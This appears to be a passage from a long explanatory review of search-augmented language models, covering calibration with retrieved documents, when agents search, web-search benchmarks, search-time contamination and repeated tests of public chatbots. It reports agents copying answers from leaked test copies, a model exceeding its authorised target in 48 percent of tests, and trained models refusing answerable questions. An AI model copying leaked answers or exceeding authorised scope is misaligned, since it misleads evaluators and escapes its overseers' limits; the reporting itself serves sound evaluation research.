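| Entropy of repeated answers, Chinese | 0.253 | 0.256 | 0.093 |

One relevant document improved every score in the table compared with none. It still helped the English model when it was one of 20 documents, with an entropy-based score of 0.033. The effect of irrelevant documents is less clear. They made the entropy-based score much worse in English but barely changed it in Chinese, and they improved the score for stated confidence. The scores also exclude refusals, which became more common with irrelevant documents, so each column covers a somewhat different set of questions.

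For Qwen, Zhou and colleagues also calculated an overall Brier score that takes refusals into account. Without documents, 42.7 percent of responses were acceptable, meaning right answers or justified refusals, and the score was 0.245. Reporting a constant confidence of 42.7 percent would have scored about the same. With one relevant document, 86.3 percent of responses were acceptable and the score was 0.079, better than the 0.118 for a constant confidence of 86.3 percent. The document therefore seems to have improved the model's judgement as well as its accuracy.

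Without documents, Qwen refused none of the questions it could usually answer, but with ten irrelevant documents, it refused 35.5 percent of them. The researchers tried two kinds of training to correct this. In R-tuning, a model learns to reply "I don't know" to questions outside its knowledge. In-context fine-tuning also puts documents in the training examples. One version used only irrelevant documents and taught the model to answer from memory or refuse. Another used only relevant documents and taught it to always answer.

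| Training | Answerable questions refused, irrelevant documents | Acceptable responses, irrelevant documents | Acceptable responses, one relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | 29.0% | 86.3% |
| R-tuning | 67.8% | 45.7% | 83.0% |
| In-context, irrelevant documents | 27.0% | 62.0% | 78.7% |
| In-context, relevant documents | 0% | 40.0% | 82.7% |

R-tuning made the model refuse nearly twice as many answerable questions, while in-context fine-tuning made it refuse fewer. But R-tuning improved the responses overall when the documents were irrelevant, because the model also refused far more questions it could not answer. The version trained on relevant documents refused no questions at all, so its lack of wrong refusals does not show that it could tell which questions it could answer.

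The version trained on irrelevant documents did best when retrieval failed and worst when retrieval succeeded. This version had learned to refuse when its weights lacked the answer, and it sometimes refused even when a document supplied one. When a relevant document was present, every form of training gave worse results than no training.

### Searching as a bet

A free search is worthwhile when it gives a better chance of a right answer than the model's memory does. By the earlier formula, this is true for the obscure fact in that example if p₀, the chance of being right from memory, is below 0.73. With the poorer index, p₀ must be below about 0.31. The right threshold therefore depends on the document collection as well as the model.

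The value of p₀ is unknown, so the system has to use its confidence instead. Ren and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT on Natural Questions, giving it passages only when it judged from the question alone that it needed them. It got fewer answers right than when it always had passages. It did better than that baseline when it saw the passages before deciding whether to use them, but that required a search for every question.

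Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KBM*, trained a separate model, the Knowledge Boundary Model, to decide whether to search. They asked a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model each training question 30 times without documents, and labelled the question "known" if at least 90 percent of the answers were right and "unknown" otherwise. A second version used the entropy of the answers instead, which requires no answer key. The separate model learned to predict these labels from the question alone, so a user's question needs only one quick check. If the prediction is "unknown", the system searches Google and passes ten results to the answering model.

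The threshold is high because searches did more harm on questions the model already got right at least 80 percent of the time than on other questions. Search results often made no difference to these questions. A search can raise accuracy on such a question by at most 20 points but can lower it to zero.

| Search policy, average over 11 datasets | Questions searched | Score | Score with the same number of searches at random |
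|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 0% | 53.4 | – |
| Knowledge Boundary Model, accuracy labels | 67.5% | 78.8 | 74.7 |
| Knowledge Boundary Model, entropy labels | 86.5% | 79.2 | 77.7 |
| Always search | 100% | 79.2 | – |

The accuracy-based version avoided about a third of the searches and lost 0.4 points. The entropy-based version lost no points, but it avoided only 13.5 percent of the searches and scored only 1.5 points more than random choice. Neither kind of label reflects how likely a search is to succeed, so the model may send a question to Google even when the search will probably find nothing.

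### Why a closed-book threshold fails after a search

The Knowledge Boundary Model decides once, before any documents are retrieved. A search agent has to decide after each search whether to answer or keep searching. A confidence threshold set without documents works for these later decisions only if a given confidence still corresponds to the same accuracy.

Suppose another search would give the right answer 70 percent of the time and costs nothing. A model whose confidence is accurate without documents should then answer whenever that confidence is above 0.70. The invented numbers below show what can happen once documents arrive:

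| Context | Confidence | Chance of being right | Best action | Action at a threshold of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 0.80 | 80% | answer | answer |
| Irrelevant documents | 0.80 | 40% | search again | answer |
| A relevant document | 0.65 | 95% | answer | search again |

Raising the threshold would correct the second case but not the third, and lowering it would do the reverse. Zhou and colleagues observed both distortions. The models were strongly overconfident when given only irrelevant documents. With one relevant document, they were underconfident on every kind of question except those they knew nothing about.

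Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, measured the stated confidence of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Natural Questions items that it got wrong in all their tests. Its average confidence was 0.879 without search, 0.901 when the prompt told it to use search, and 0.948 after training to search. If the model searched only when its confidence was below 0.90, it would search at the first average, but at the trained agent's average it would stop and give its wrong answer.

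This seems to contradict Ren and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 judged fewer of its answers right when it had passages, but the two studies measured different things, and the Qwen model was much smaller. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, notes that other studies also disagree on whether search improves calibration, and suggests that the effect depends on the task and subject. Calibration also depends on the tool. Xuan and colleagues found that average confidence in wrong answers on a set of mathematics problems fell from 0.971 to 0.890 in a version trained to run code. Running a program gives definite feedback, while a search can return a plausible page that is wrong or irrelevant.

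Zhou and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty twice, once without documents and once with them:

ΔU = U(with documents) − U(without documents)

Their system uses the first measurement to judge whether the weights hold the answer, and uses the change to judge what the documents contributed. It can refuse only if neither source seems to have the answer. In a test with only irrelevant documents, an untrained model using a single threshold refused 77.0 percent of the questions it should have answered. The two-stage method reduced this to 28.2 percent and raised the share of acceptable responses from 43.7 to 52.3 percent. The researchers had to tune the thresholds on similar questions, and the method requires sampling answers with and without documents.

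### Searching too little and too much

Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, tested when commercial models from 2024 and 2025 choose to search. They wrote 200 questions about news from November 17 and 18, 2025, which they believe is after the models' cutoffs, and 200 about well-known facts. One news question asked which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Each question had four possible answers and a "not enough information" option. The share of questions on which the models searched was:

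| Model | News, with a time word such as "recent" or "2025" | News, no time word | Well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 98% | 82% | 1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 99% | 77% | 1% |
| Mistral Small | 34% | 2% | 0% |

The researchers could not reliably tell when the other two models, from Anthropic and Google, had searched. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched mostly when they needed to, but the wording of the question partly affected whether all three models in the table searched. The models are therefore more likely to answer a question about a new fact from memory if its wording doesn't suggest that the fact is new.

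Mistral Small seemed to detect gaps in its knowledge but often did not search to fill them. It did not search on 152 of the news questions and chose "not enough information" on 90 of those. When it did search, it was right 38 times out of 39. Without search, it declined 43 percent of the news questions and almost none of the others, so a general reluctance to answer does not fully explain the result. The instructions may have discouraged searching, since they told the model to search only for current information or obscure facts. Grok 4 Fast had the same instruction and searched anyway, while GPT-5 mini never received it because of an error in the test program.

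Searching too much creates a different problem, because it can lead models to answer questions they should decline. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,188 questions. Half of the questions, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", had no proper answer. On average, search raised the share of answerable questions that the models got right from 55.5 to 68.8 percent, but it lowered the share of unanswerable questions that they correctly declined from 54.7 to 47.7 percent.

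One reason is that few pages state that a question has no answer. Models declined to answer about 90 percent of the time or more when all the retrieved documents indicated that the question had no answer, but less than 20 percent of the time when all of them appeared to support one. Only 13 to 22 percent of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. Prompts that encouraged models to consider declining raised correct refusals by an average of 11.5 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. Adding artificial documents about unanswerability to the collection gained only 3.6 points.

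Further searching can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *KnowGPO* (2026) describes an agent that had to find a word quoted in an article on depictions of dragons. It found the right word, "fluffy", by its eighth step but kept searching for four more turns. It came across "soften" and "satirize" in other texts and answered "softened".

Several groups now train agents to judge for themselves when to stop. *SAAS* (2026) penalises a search only if the agent could already answer without it, and updates this assessment during training because the agent's abilities change. *KbSD* (2026) trains agents on the four knowledge states. It reduced a measure of unreliable responses from 58.0 to 41.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but the agent still sometimes searched for facts it could recall. Xuan and colleagues instead reward accurate confidence, starting from this formula:

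reward = o − λ(q − o)²

Here o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If λ is 1, right and wrong answers with zero confidence both earn nothing. If λ is 1/3, a right answer earns at least 2/3, so the agent always gains by being right. Their best results came from another formula that also keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers separate.

Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRAG*, compare an agent's actions with its own estimate of whether it can answer. At each step during training, they ask the model separately whether it can answer confidently from what it has, and calculate:

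b = P(Yes) − P(No)

The researchers call it over-searching when the agent searches although b is positive, and under-searching when it answers although b is negative. A correct final answer earns a bonus of up to 10 percent, depending on how many of the agent's steps matched b. Wrong answers earn nothing, because an agent can consistently follow a mistaken estimate. When the researchers also rewarded consistency on wrong answers, a 3-billion-parameter agent searched less and its accuracy fell from 41.7 to 39.6 percent.

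The 7-billion-parameter MetaRAG agent answered 45.4 percent of questions correctly on seven datasets, using an average of 1.74 searches. Search-R1, an agent rewarded in training only for correct final answers, scored 39.6 percent with 2.61 searches. Qi and colleagues also tested how well each model's uncertainty separated the questions it could answer from those it could not. On a scale where chance is 50 and perfect separation is 100, the original model scored 59.5 and the MetaRAG agent scored 60.2. Search-R1 and two other search agents scored lower than the original model, so learning to search had made their uncertainty a weaker guide to what they could answer.

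## Benchmarks for models that search the web

A search benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers give to search agents. An agent's score is the share it answers correctly, and readers usually take it as a measure of how well the agent finds information. The score can overstate this ability if the answers were already in the model's weights, or if the agent found the test and its answers online.

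BrowseComp, a widely used search benchmark, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) cites one that asks for a 1990s television series. One of its actors was born in Tennessee, another was an immigrant from the Caribbean, and a third had a father who worked in law enforcement for more than 30 years. A search for all these details at once is unlikely to find the series, but anyone who thinks of the right one can check its cast. BrowseComp's developers confirmed that the models of the time, including ChatGPT with browsing, could not solve the questions.

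An agent can solve such a question by working through pages about actors, or by thinking of the series and then checking it. Let k be the share of questions whose answers the model can produce from its weights, v the share of these that it gets right when it searches, and f the share of the other questions that it gets right by searching. Then:

score = k·v + (1 − k)·f

Suppose, with invented numbers, that v is 0.9 for two agents. Agent A has k = 0.4 and f = 0.4, while agent B has k = 0.2 and f = 0.525. Both score 60 percent on the benchmark. On questions that neither model knows anything about, A would score 40 percent and B 52.5 percent, so B is better at finding new information despite their equal benchmark scores.

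### Answering without searching

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of the same name, also estimates how much of BrowseComp models can answer from memory. The researchers removed all search tools and gave each model four attempts at each question, counting a question as solved if any attempt was right. Scores on BrowseComp ranged from 20.4 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5 percent for MiniMax M2.5.

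The same closed-book test was also run on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions; and GAIA, a set of general tasks that call for tools. Across 24 combinations of model and question set, the average score was 38.9 percent, and the highest was 62.0 percent, for Kimi K2.6 on BrowseComp-ZH.

Search raised MiniMax's BrowseComp score by 28.5 points to 73.0 percent and DeepSeek's by 49.4 points to 69.8 percent. Their final scores were similar, but MiniMax could have produced many more of its answers without searching.

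These closed-book scores look high partly because they count the best of four attempts and the models were told to make their best guess when uncertain. If all questions were equally hard, a model that was right in 14 percent of single attempts would solve 44.5 percent of questions within four. Since some questions are easier than others, MiniMax's rate for single attempts could be anywhere between these two figures. A model could also guess correctly without having seen the question in training, by combining facts it learned from unrelated pages.

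### Searching with the evidence removed

The next experiment tested what agents do when a search can't confirm a correct guess. It used a fixed collection of 100,195 documents that Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, had assembled for 830 of the BrowseComp questions. For each question, people had marked the pages that support the answer. The collection also contains "hard negatives", pages that a search for parts of the question returns but that don't lead to the answer. The *LiveBrowseComp* researchers removed every supporting page and let the agents search the rest. The scores again count the best of four attempts:

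| Model | No search | Search, supporting pages removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

All six models did worse with this search tool than with none. The researchers conclude that agents mainly use the web to confirm answers already in their weights, and search without direction when they can't. They call this intrinsic knowledge dependence.

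The researchers traced the key information in each of the agents' queries to the place where it first appeared. For every model they traced, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in a retrieved page. The share rose above 60 percent in later rounds of searching. When a search returned a supporting page, the agents used its evidence in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

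The experiment with missing pages affected the agents' chance of confirming an answer, but it also left them with a collection full of misleading pages. Such pages can make models answer wrongly, as Ren and colleagues found, or refuse questions that they could answer without documents. An agent could therefore do badly on this test even if it did not depend especially on its own knowledge. A search tool that returned nothing would separate the effect of missing evidence from that of misleading text.

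The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to commit to their best candidate, while the standard search prompt told them to cross-check sources and "avoid unsupported speculation". An agent following the second prompt would have had reason to drop a correct guess it could not support.

Losing confidence in such a guess is also reasonable. Let p be the chance that a guess is right, and r the chance that searching finds support for a right guess. If searching never finds support for a wrong one, then after a failed search:

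P(right | no support found) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

With p = 0.25 and r = 0.8, the chance that the guess is right falls from 25 percent to about 6 percent. The agents could not have known that someone had removed the pages. But an unlikely guess may still be the best available answer, and an agent that has to answer should not replace it with a less likely one. If the agents did this, it was a fault.

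Forming a guess and checking it is a legitimate way to search. Someone who knows television well would answer the example question by thinking of likely series and looking up their casts. For the user, an answer the agent recalled and confirmed on a reliable page is as good as one it discovered there. The tracing also can't fully separate memory from inference, because an agent may read two pages and draw a conclusion that first appears in its reasoning. The low use of supporting pages is more worrying, although an agent might not repeat a fact it already knew.

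The closed-book scores are therefore better evidence about BrowseComp than the experiment with missing pages. They show that a BrowseComp score reflects both what a model already knows and how well it searches, whether or not the way agents search is a flaw.

### Questions about the last 90 days

The new benchmark, LiveBrowseComp, is designed to bring k close to zero. Each of its 335 questions depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark's construction. The researchers started from six databases of new events: world news, films and television, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They removed famous events, because models can learn about them within days through updates after the main training. They also removed facts that might soon change, such as a film's total box-office takings.

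The question writers first had to solve at least two of ten BrowseComp questions. They had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up on it. They then wrote questions whose answers did not appear in the first three pages of search results for the question text. One writer started from an eight-minute film released in March 2026, *Where do I go from Here?* The question describes the film's themes and its two production companies, one of which is named after a budgeting method that starts each cycle from zero.

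Other people then checked the questions and discarded any that someone could solve within 30 minutes or answer using only older pages. To find questions with more than one valid answer, they had four models attempt each question eight times with search, and checked every answer.

Without search, every model scored below 2 percent. The researchers also gave questions from both benchmarks to people who had not helped to write them. These people solved 30 percent of the BrowseComp questions and 31 percent of the LiveBrowseComp questions, in similar amounts of time. The agents did much worse on the new questions. These scores are averages over four attempts:

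| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | −35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | −28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | −27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | −34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | −27.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | −30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | −23.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | −30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | −32.4 |
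| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | −30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | −13.8 |

MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro follow the pattern in the formula. They are one point apart on BrowseComp, but DeepSeek, which could answer far fewer BrowseComp questions from memory, is ten points ahead on LiveBrowseComp. Other models fit the pattern less well. GLM 5.1's score fell slightly more than MiniMax's between the two benchmarks, even though MiniMax's closed-book score was almost twice as high, so something besides memory must affect the size of the drop.

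The change in rankings is also smaller than it first appears, and the same three models lead both lists. The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two benchmarks, where 1 would mean identical rankings, compared with 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH. Much of the difference comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which rose from last place to sixth. Without it, the scores in the table give a correlation of about 0.92.

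The two sets of questions were about equally hard for people with a browser, but they may not be for agents. All the agents used one search service, which may cover new and obscure pages poorly. The researchers assume that people gain nothing from what they already know, but people may also have recognised some of the older subjects on BrowseComp.

LiveBrowseComp also weakens the claim that search collapses without prior knowledge, since agents that knew almost none of the answers still found 28 to 43 percent of them. Eight of the eleven agents did better than the people, whereas on BrowseComp every agent had beaten the people by more than 20 points. Prior knowledge may account for much of that larger lead.

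### Finding the test online

Search-time contamination occurs when an agent finds the test questions or their answers online during the test. Unlike ordinary contamination, in which test questions get into a model's training data, it can affect a model that was not trained on the test questions.

Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI (2025) named the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They tested three search agents from the company Perplexity and checked whether the agents had retrieved copies of the tests from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. The agents did so for about 3.4 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1 percent in SimpleQA, and 2 to 4 percent in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In one case, an agent worked out an answer but then gave a different one that it found in a copy of the test.

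Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the contaminated questions again, to check whether those questions were simply easier. Accuracy on them fell by about 15 points. Since they were about 3 percent of the total, the leaks added roughly half a point to the overall score. That could change the order of two closely matched agents but can't explain a large lead.

This check only covered pages on Hugging Face with the name of the test in their address, so it missed copies on other sites. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked at the contents of the pages as well. They distinguish three levels:

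- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results contain a link that suggests a test dataset or an exam website, but the agent has not opened it.
- Question-context leakage: the agent opens a page that contains the question's wording or the passage behind it, but not the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: the agent opens a page that contains both the question and the answer.

A program looked for suspicious web addresses and for long stretches of text shared with the question. A language model judged whether a page gave away the answer. On one dataset, it found 83 percent of the cases that people had identified and raised no false alarms.

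Most of the tests used Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent whose searches the researchers could follow step by step. They ran it on six sets of medical and scientific questions. The first column below is calculated from their counts:

| Question set | Questions with an explicit answer leak | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 8% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
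| Medbullets | 3% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 3% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 2% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 1% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

MedMCQA comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and exam-preparation websites have copied many of its questions. The agent answered about 95 percent of the leaked questions correctly. Assuming that without search it would have done as well on these as on the average question, the leaks account for about 5 of the 15 points it gained by searching. On MedXpertQA, explicit leaks can account for at most 1 point of the 12-point gain.

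Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4 percent, most on Humanity's Last Exam. There, the agent scored 24.8 percent on all 149 questions and 20.8 percent on the 77 without any leak, a gap that matches the estimate. But the comparison assumes that both groups were equally hard. The agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, so such answers can have added at most two points.

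Links to test datasets had no consistent effect on their own. The agent did better on questions with such links in four of the six sets and worse in the other two. Finding the question without its answer didn't reliably help either. Opening a page that explicitly gave the answer usually had an immediate effect. In MedQA, the agent's current answer was right in 8 percent of cases just before it opened such a page and in 90 percent just afterwards. Part of this jump is because the researchers counted an agent with no answer yet as wrong.

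Commercial agents find leaked answers too. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97 percent without search and 99 percent with it, so the leaks made little difference to its score. Another agent, Valyu, found no leaked answers to these questions, apparently because it searches selected sources such as PubMed, an index of medical research. But Valyu's leakage rate was 78 percent on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in that index.

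The PubMedQA result also raises the question of what should count as contamination. An agent that finds the research article behind a medical question has done what a user would want, but one that copies the answer from an exam-preparation site has skipped the work the test was meant to measure. Researchers have to decide which pages would also turn up for a real user's question.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

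Tests of forecasting have a similar problem. Researchers often ask a model to forecast an event whose outcome they already know, because waiting for new events can take months or years. They limit the model's search to pages from before a chosen date, but the test works only if no later information reaches the model.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) describes several ways in which a search limited to older pages can still reveal later information. The search engine may have the wrong date for a page, or someone may have updated the page since. Even when every page is old enough, the engine ranks the results using present-day information. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the Covid-19 pandemic began. The selection of pages can therefore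 hint at later events even when none of the pages mentions them.

A model can sometimes work out the answer from the question without searching. Suppose a researcher in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have marked the answer "yes" by 2025. A model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can therefore infer that the answer is "no". A model may also know about events that happened after its stated cutoff, so Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months between the cutoff and the events tested, or using only events from after the model's release.

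El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how often date filters fail. For each of 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, they searched for pages from before the question opened. The searches returned at least one page that directly revealed the outcome for 41 percent of the questions on Google and 55 percent on DuckDuckGo. Some pages had later information in the main text, and others had it in a list of related articles. One page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran up to 2025 revealed an outcome because it mentioned no war.

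The researchers then had gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, forecast 93 events with different groups of pages. Its Brier scores, for which lower is better, were:

| Pages given to the model | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with major leaks | 0.108 |

With no pages or only legitimate ones, the model's error was barely below 0.25, the error from always answering 50 percent. The leaked pages cut the error by more than half. This result probably overstates the effect in an ordinary test, because the researchers chose only questions with a direct leak and separated the leaked pages from the rest. The same model also judged which pages contained leaks, so it may have misread a page in the same way when judging it and when using it to answer.

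These failures also affect efforts to prevent search-time contamination. When Han and colleagues tried to limit searches to pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA fell. The filter relied on the dates listed for each page, so some later pages may have remained, and scores might have fallen further without them.

### What the remedies cost

Benchmarks are easiest to repeat on a fixed collection of documents. On the live web, pages change or disappear, and search companies alter their rankings without notice. Publishing a study can also change later results. Han and colleagues asked for several copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed or restricted, so anyone who repeats their experiment may find fewer leaks. Saving the pages that an agent opened lets others check that run, but doesn't help test a new agent, which will write different queries and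 need different pages.

With a fixed collection, researchers can also change one part of the system at a time. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5 scored 55.9 percent with BM25, an older retriever that matches words, and 70.1 percent with a newer one that matches meaning. GPT-4.1 scored 14.6 percent with BM25, 35.4 percent with the newer retriever, and 93.5 percent when given all the supporting pages. Most of its errors therefore came from failing to find the right pages rather than failing to understand them, which a score on the live web would not have shown.

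Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the collection, which covers only 830 of the 1,266 questions. OpenAI's o3 model first searched for supporting pages, given each answer, and Chen and colleagues dropped the questions for which they could not assemble enough evidence. The remaining questions may be the ones that suit AI search best. The collection is also much smaller than the web. When Chen and colleagues expanded it to nearly 10 million documents, a Qwen model's score with the newer retriever fell from 10.4 to 7.1 percent, although their conclusions about which systems worked best did not change.

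A fixed collection also can't stop models from learning the answers, as the closed-book scores of 20 to 45 percent on BrowseComp-Plus show. *LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reuses old questions by rewriting the supporting text to give a new, false answer and counting that answer as correct. A model that relies on memory then gets the question wrong. But this creates a knowledge conflict, so a model that rightly distrusts a false document also loses points. The method can't work on the live web, where other pages still give the true answer.

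New questions about recent facts keep models from answering from memory or from old copies of the test, but only for a time. LiveBrowseComp dates from May 2026, so its recent facts come from roughly February to May. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's current models have knowledge cutoffs in April and June, so they may have learned some of the facts that GPT-5.4 had to look up. The questions are also on Hugging Face, where agents have found other tests. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as state of the art in browsing, but a high LiveBrowseComp score would be weaker evidence of search ability for this model than for GPT-5.4. The researchers would have to write new questions and repeat the closed-book test for each generation of models.

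Writing such questions by hand takes a lot of work, but a program can produce simpler ones. *AntiLeakBench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds questions from facts in Wikidata, a public database, that changed after a model's cutoff. When Lionel Messi moved from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, for example, the program could generate a question about which team he plays for and attach an updated Wikipedia article. People who checked a sample found more than 96 percent of the answers correct. Developers can rebuild the test for each new model with little effort, but it supplies the documents, so it tests reading rather than search.

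Blocking websites is easy and doesn't require new questions. Han and colleagues found that blocking Hugging Face lowered overall scores only slightly, but copies of the questions remain on other sites. A block can also remove pages that an agent could legitimately use. Some test developers require people to register before downloading the questions, or add a marker string that lets companies filter the test out of training data. Neither stops someone from reposting the questions, and Han and colleagues found copies with the marker removed. They recommend using several filters together and checking the agent's searches afterwards.

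Such barriers also work only if the agent respects them. OpenAI tests whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without the safeguards in the company's products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

Private questions make copying harder. Google DeepMind (2025) and Kaggle, a data-science platform, launched the FACTS suite, which keeps some of its questions private and has Kaggle run the tests. Outsiders can't inspect the private questions for mistakes, so they have to trust Kaggle and Google. The suite also gives separate scores for answering from memory and answering with a search tool. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, report these results, among others:

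| Model | Closed-book questions | Search questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |

A model with a low closed-book score can still do well with search. Claude 4.5 Opus was 46 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on the closed-book questions but only 11 points behind on the search questions. Some of the 46-point gap may come from Claude declining to answer, as it did on the closed-book test AA-Omniscience.

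The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores does not measure the gain from search. The closed-book test contains only questions that were difficult for a group of open models, and Wikipedia supports every answer. A model may also be able to answer some of the search test's questions without searching. To count these, a tester has to run the search test without the search tool as well, as *LiveBrowseComp* did. This adds little to the cost, since closed-book attempts need no searches.

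## Repeated tests of public assistants

In the benchmarks above, researchers mostly chose the model, the search tool and the instructions themselves. Most people use assistants that a company has set up and keeps changing. The company decides when the assistant searches, where it searches and which version of the model answers, and it can change any of these without telling users. The live web also changes. An outside tester controls only what to ask and when to ask it.

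Testing a public assistant measures what its users get, including faults that a laboratory copy might not reproduce. But the tester sees only the share of correct answers, not the other terms in the formula for the whole system: the chance of a search, the chance that the search succeeds and the model's accuracy without documents. Asking the same question on many days helps show how stable the answers are.

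### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, spent ten weeks in 2026 asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which came out that October, covers 22 questions, from simple factual queries to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* puts the number of models at five. Full Fact's staff wrote benchmark answers and assessed the chatbots' responses by hand on five criteria:

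- Factuality: the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: the chatbot communicates uncertainty, cites good sources and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: the information is current, and the chatbot recognises when its knowledge may be out of date.
- Consistency: the chatbot gives materially the same answer on different days and to different wordings.
- Civic responsibility: answers on democratic questions are balanced and don't spread misinformation.

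Many of the answers were reliable, and no model repeated the false claims on which some of the more sensitive questions were based. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or did not reflect changes to a policy or figure. Full Fact points out that such mistakes can affect people's rights and entitlements. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found similar errors in its test. ChatGPT sent people looking for lost pensions to a service that no longer exists, and Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

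As with the president of Peru, the answer alone doesn't show whether an outdated tax rate came from the weights or from an old web page.

Several models also gave a single rule for the whole United Kingdom in cases where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. Such an answer can be correct in London but wrong in Cardiff, so its score depends on how strictly the marker treats missing caveats.

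Full Fact found clear inconsistency in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. Chance alone would produce some changes from day to day. If a chatbot had a constant 90 percent chance of answering a question correctly and was asked it once a day for 70 days, it would give a wrong answer followed by a right one the next day about six times (69 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 6.2).

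Daily testing can separate this noise from a lasting change. Seven wrong answers followed by seven right ones would occur by chance in only about one in 16,000 two-week periods, even if the assistant had a constant 50 percent chance of answering correctly, the rate that makes this pattern most likely. The pattern would show that something had changed but wouldn't identify the cause.

Asking the same 22 questions every day for 70 days yields 1,540 answers per chatbot, but they cover only 22 subjects, and the results could be quite different with another 22.

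### One claim, before and after a correction

In an earlier trial, which began in February 2026, Full Fact's reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models about false claims just before publishing an article debunking each claim, and asked again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Full Fact does not give the total number of questions, so the error rate can't be calculated.

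One question concerned a false claim that the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK. Grok correctly answered that Starmer had not, but wrongly added that Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected this but incorrectly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

At least six things could have differed between the two answers:

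- The web now contained Full Fact's article, and perhaps other coverage.
- The search engine may have ranked the same pages differently.
- Grok may have searched on one occasion and answered from memory on the other.
- xAI, Grok's developer, may have updated the model. Full Fact had used Grok 4 without specifying a particular version.
- xAI may have changed the hidden instructions that accompany a user's question.
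- The model may simply have chosen different words.

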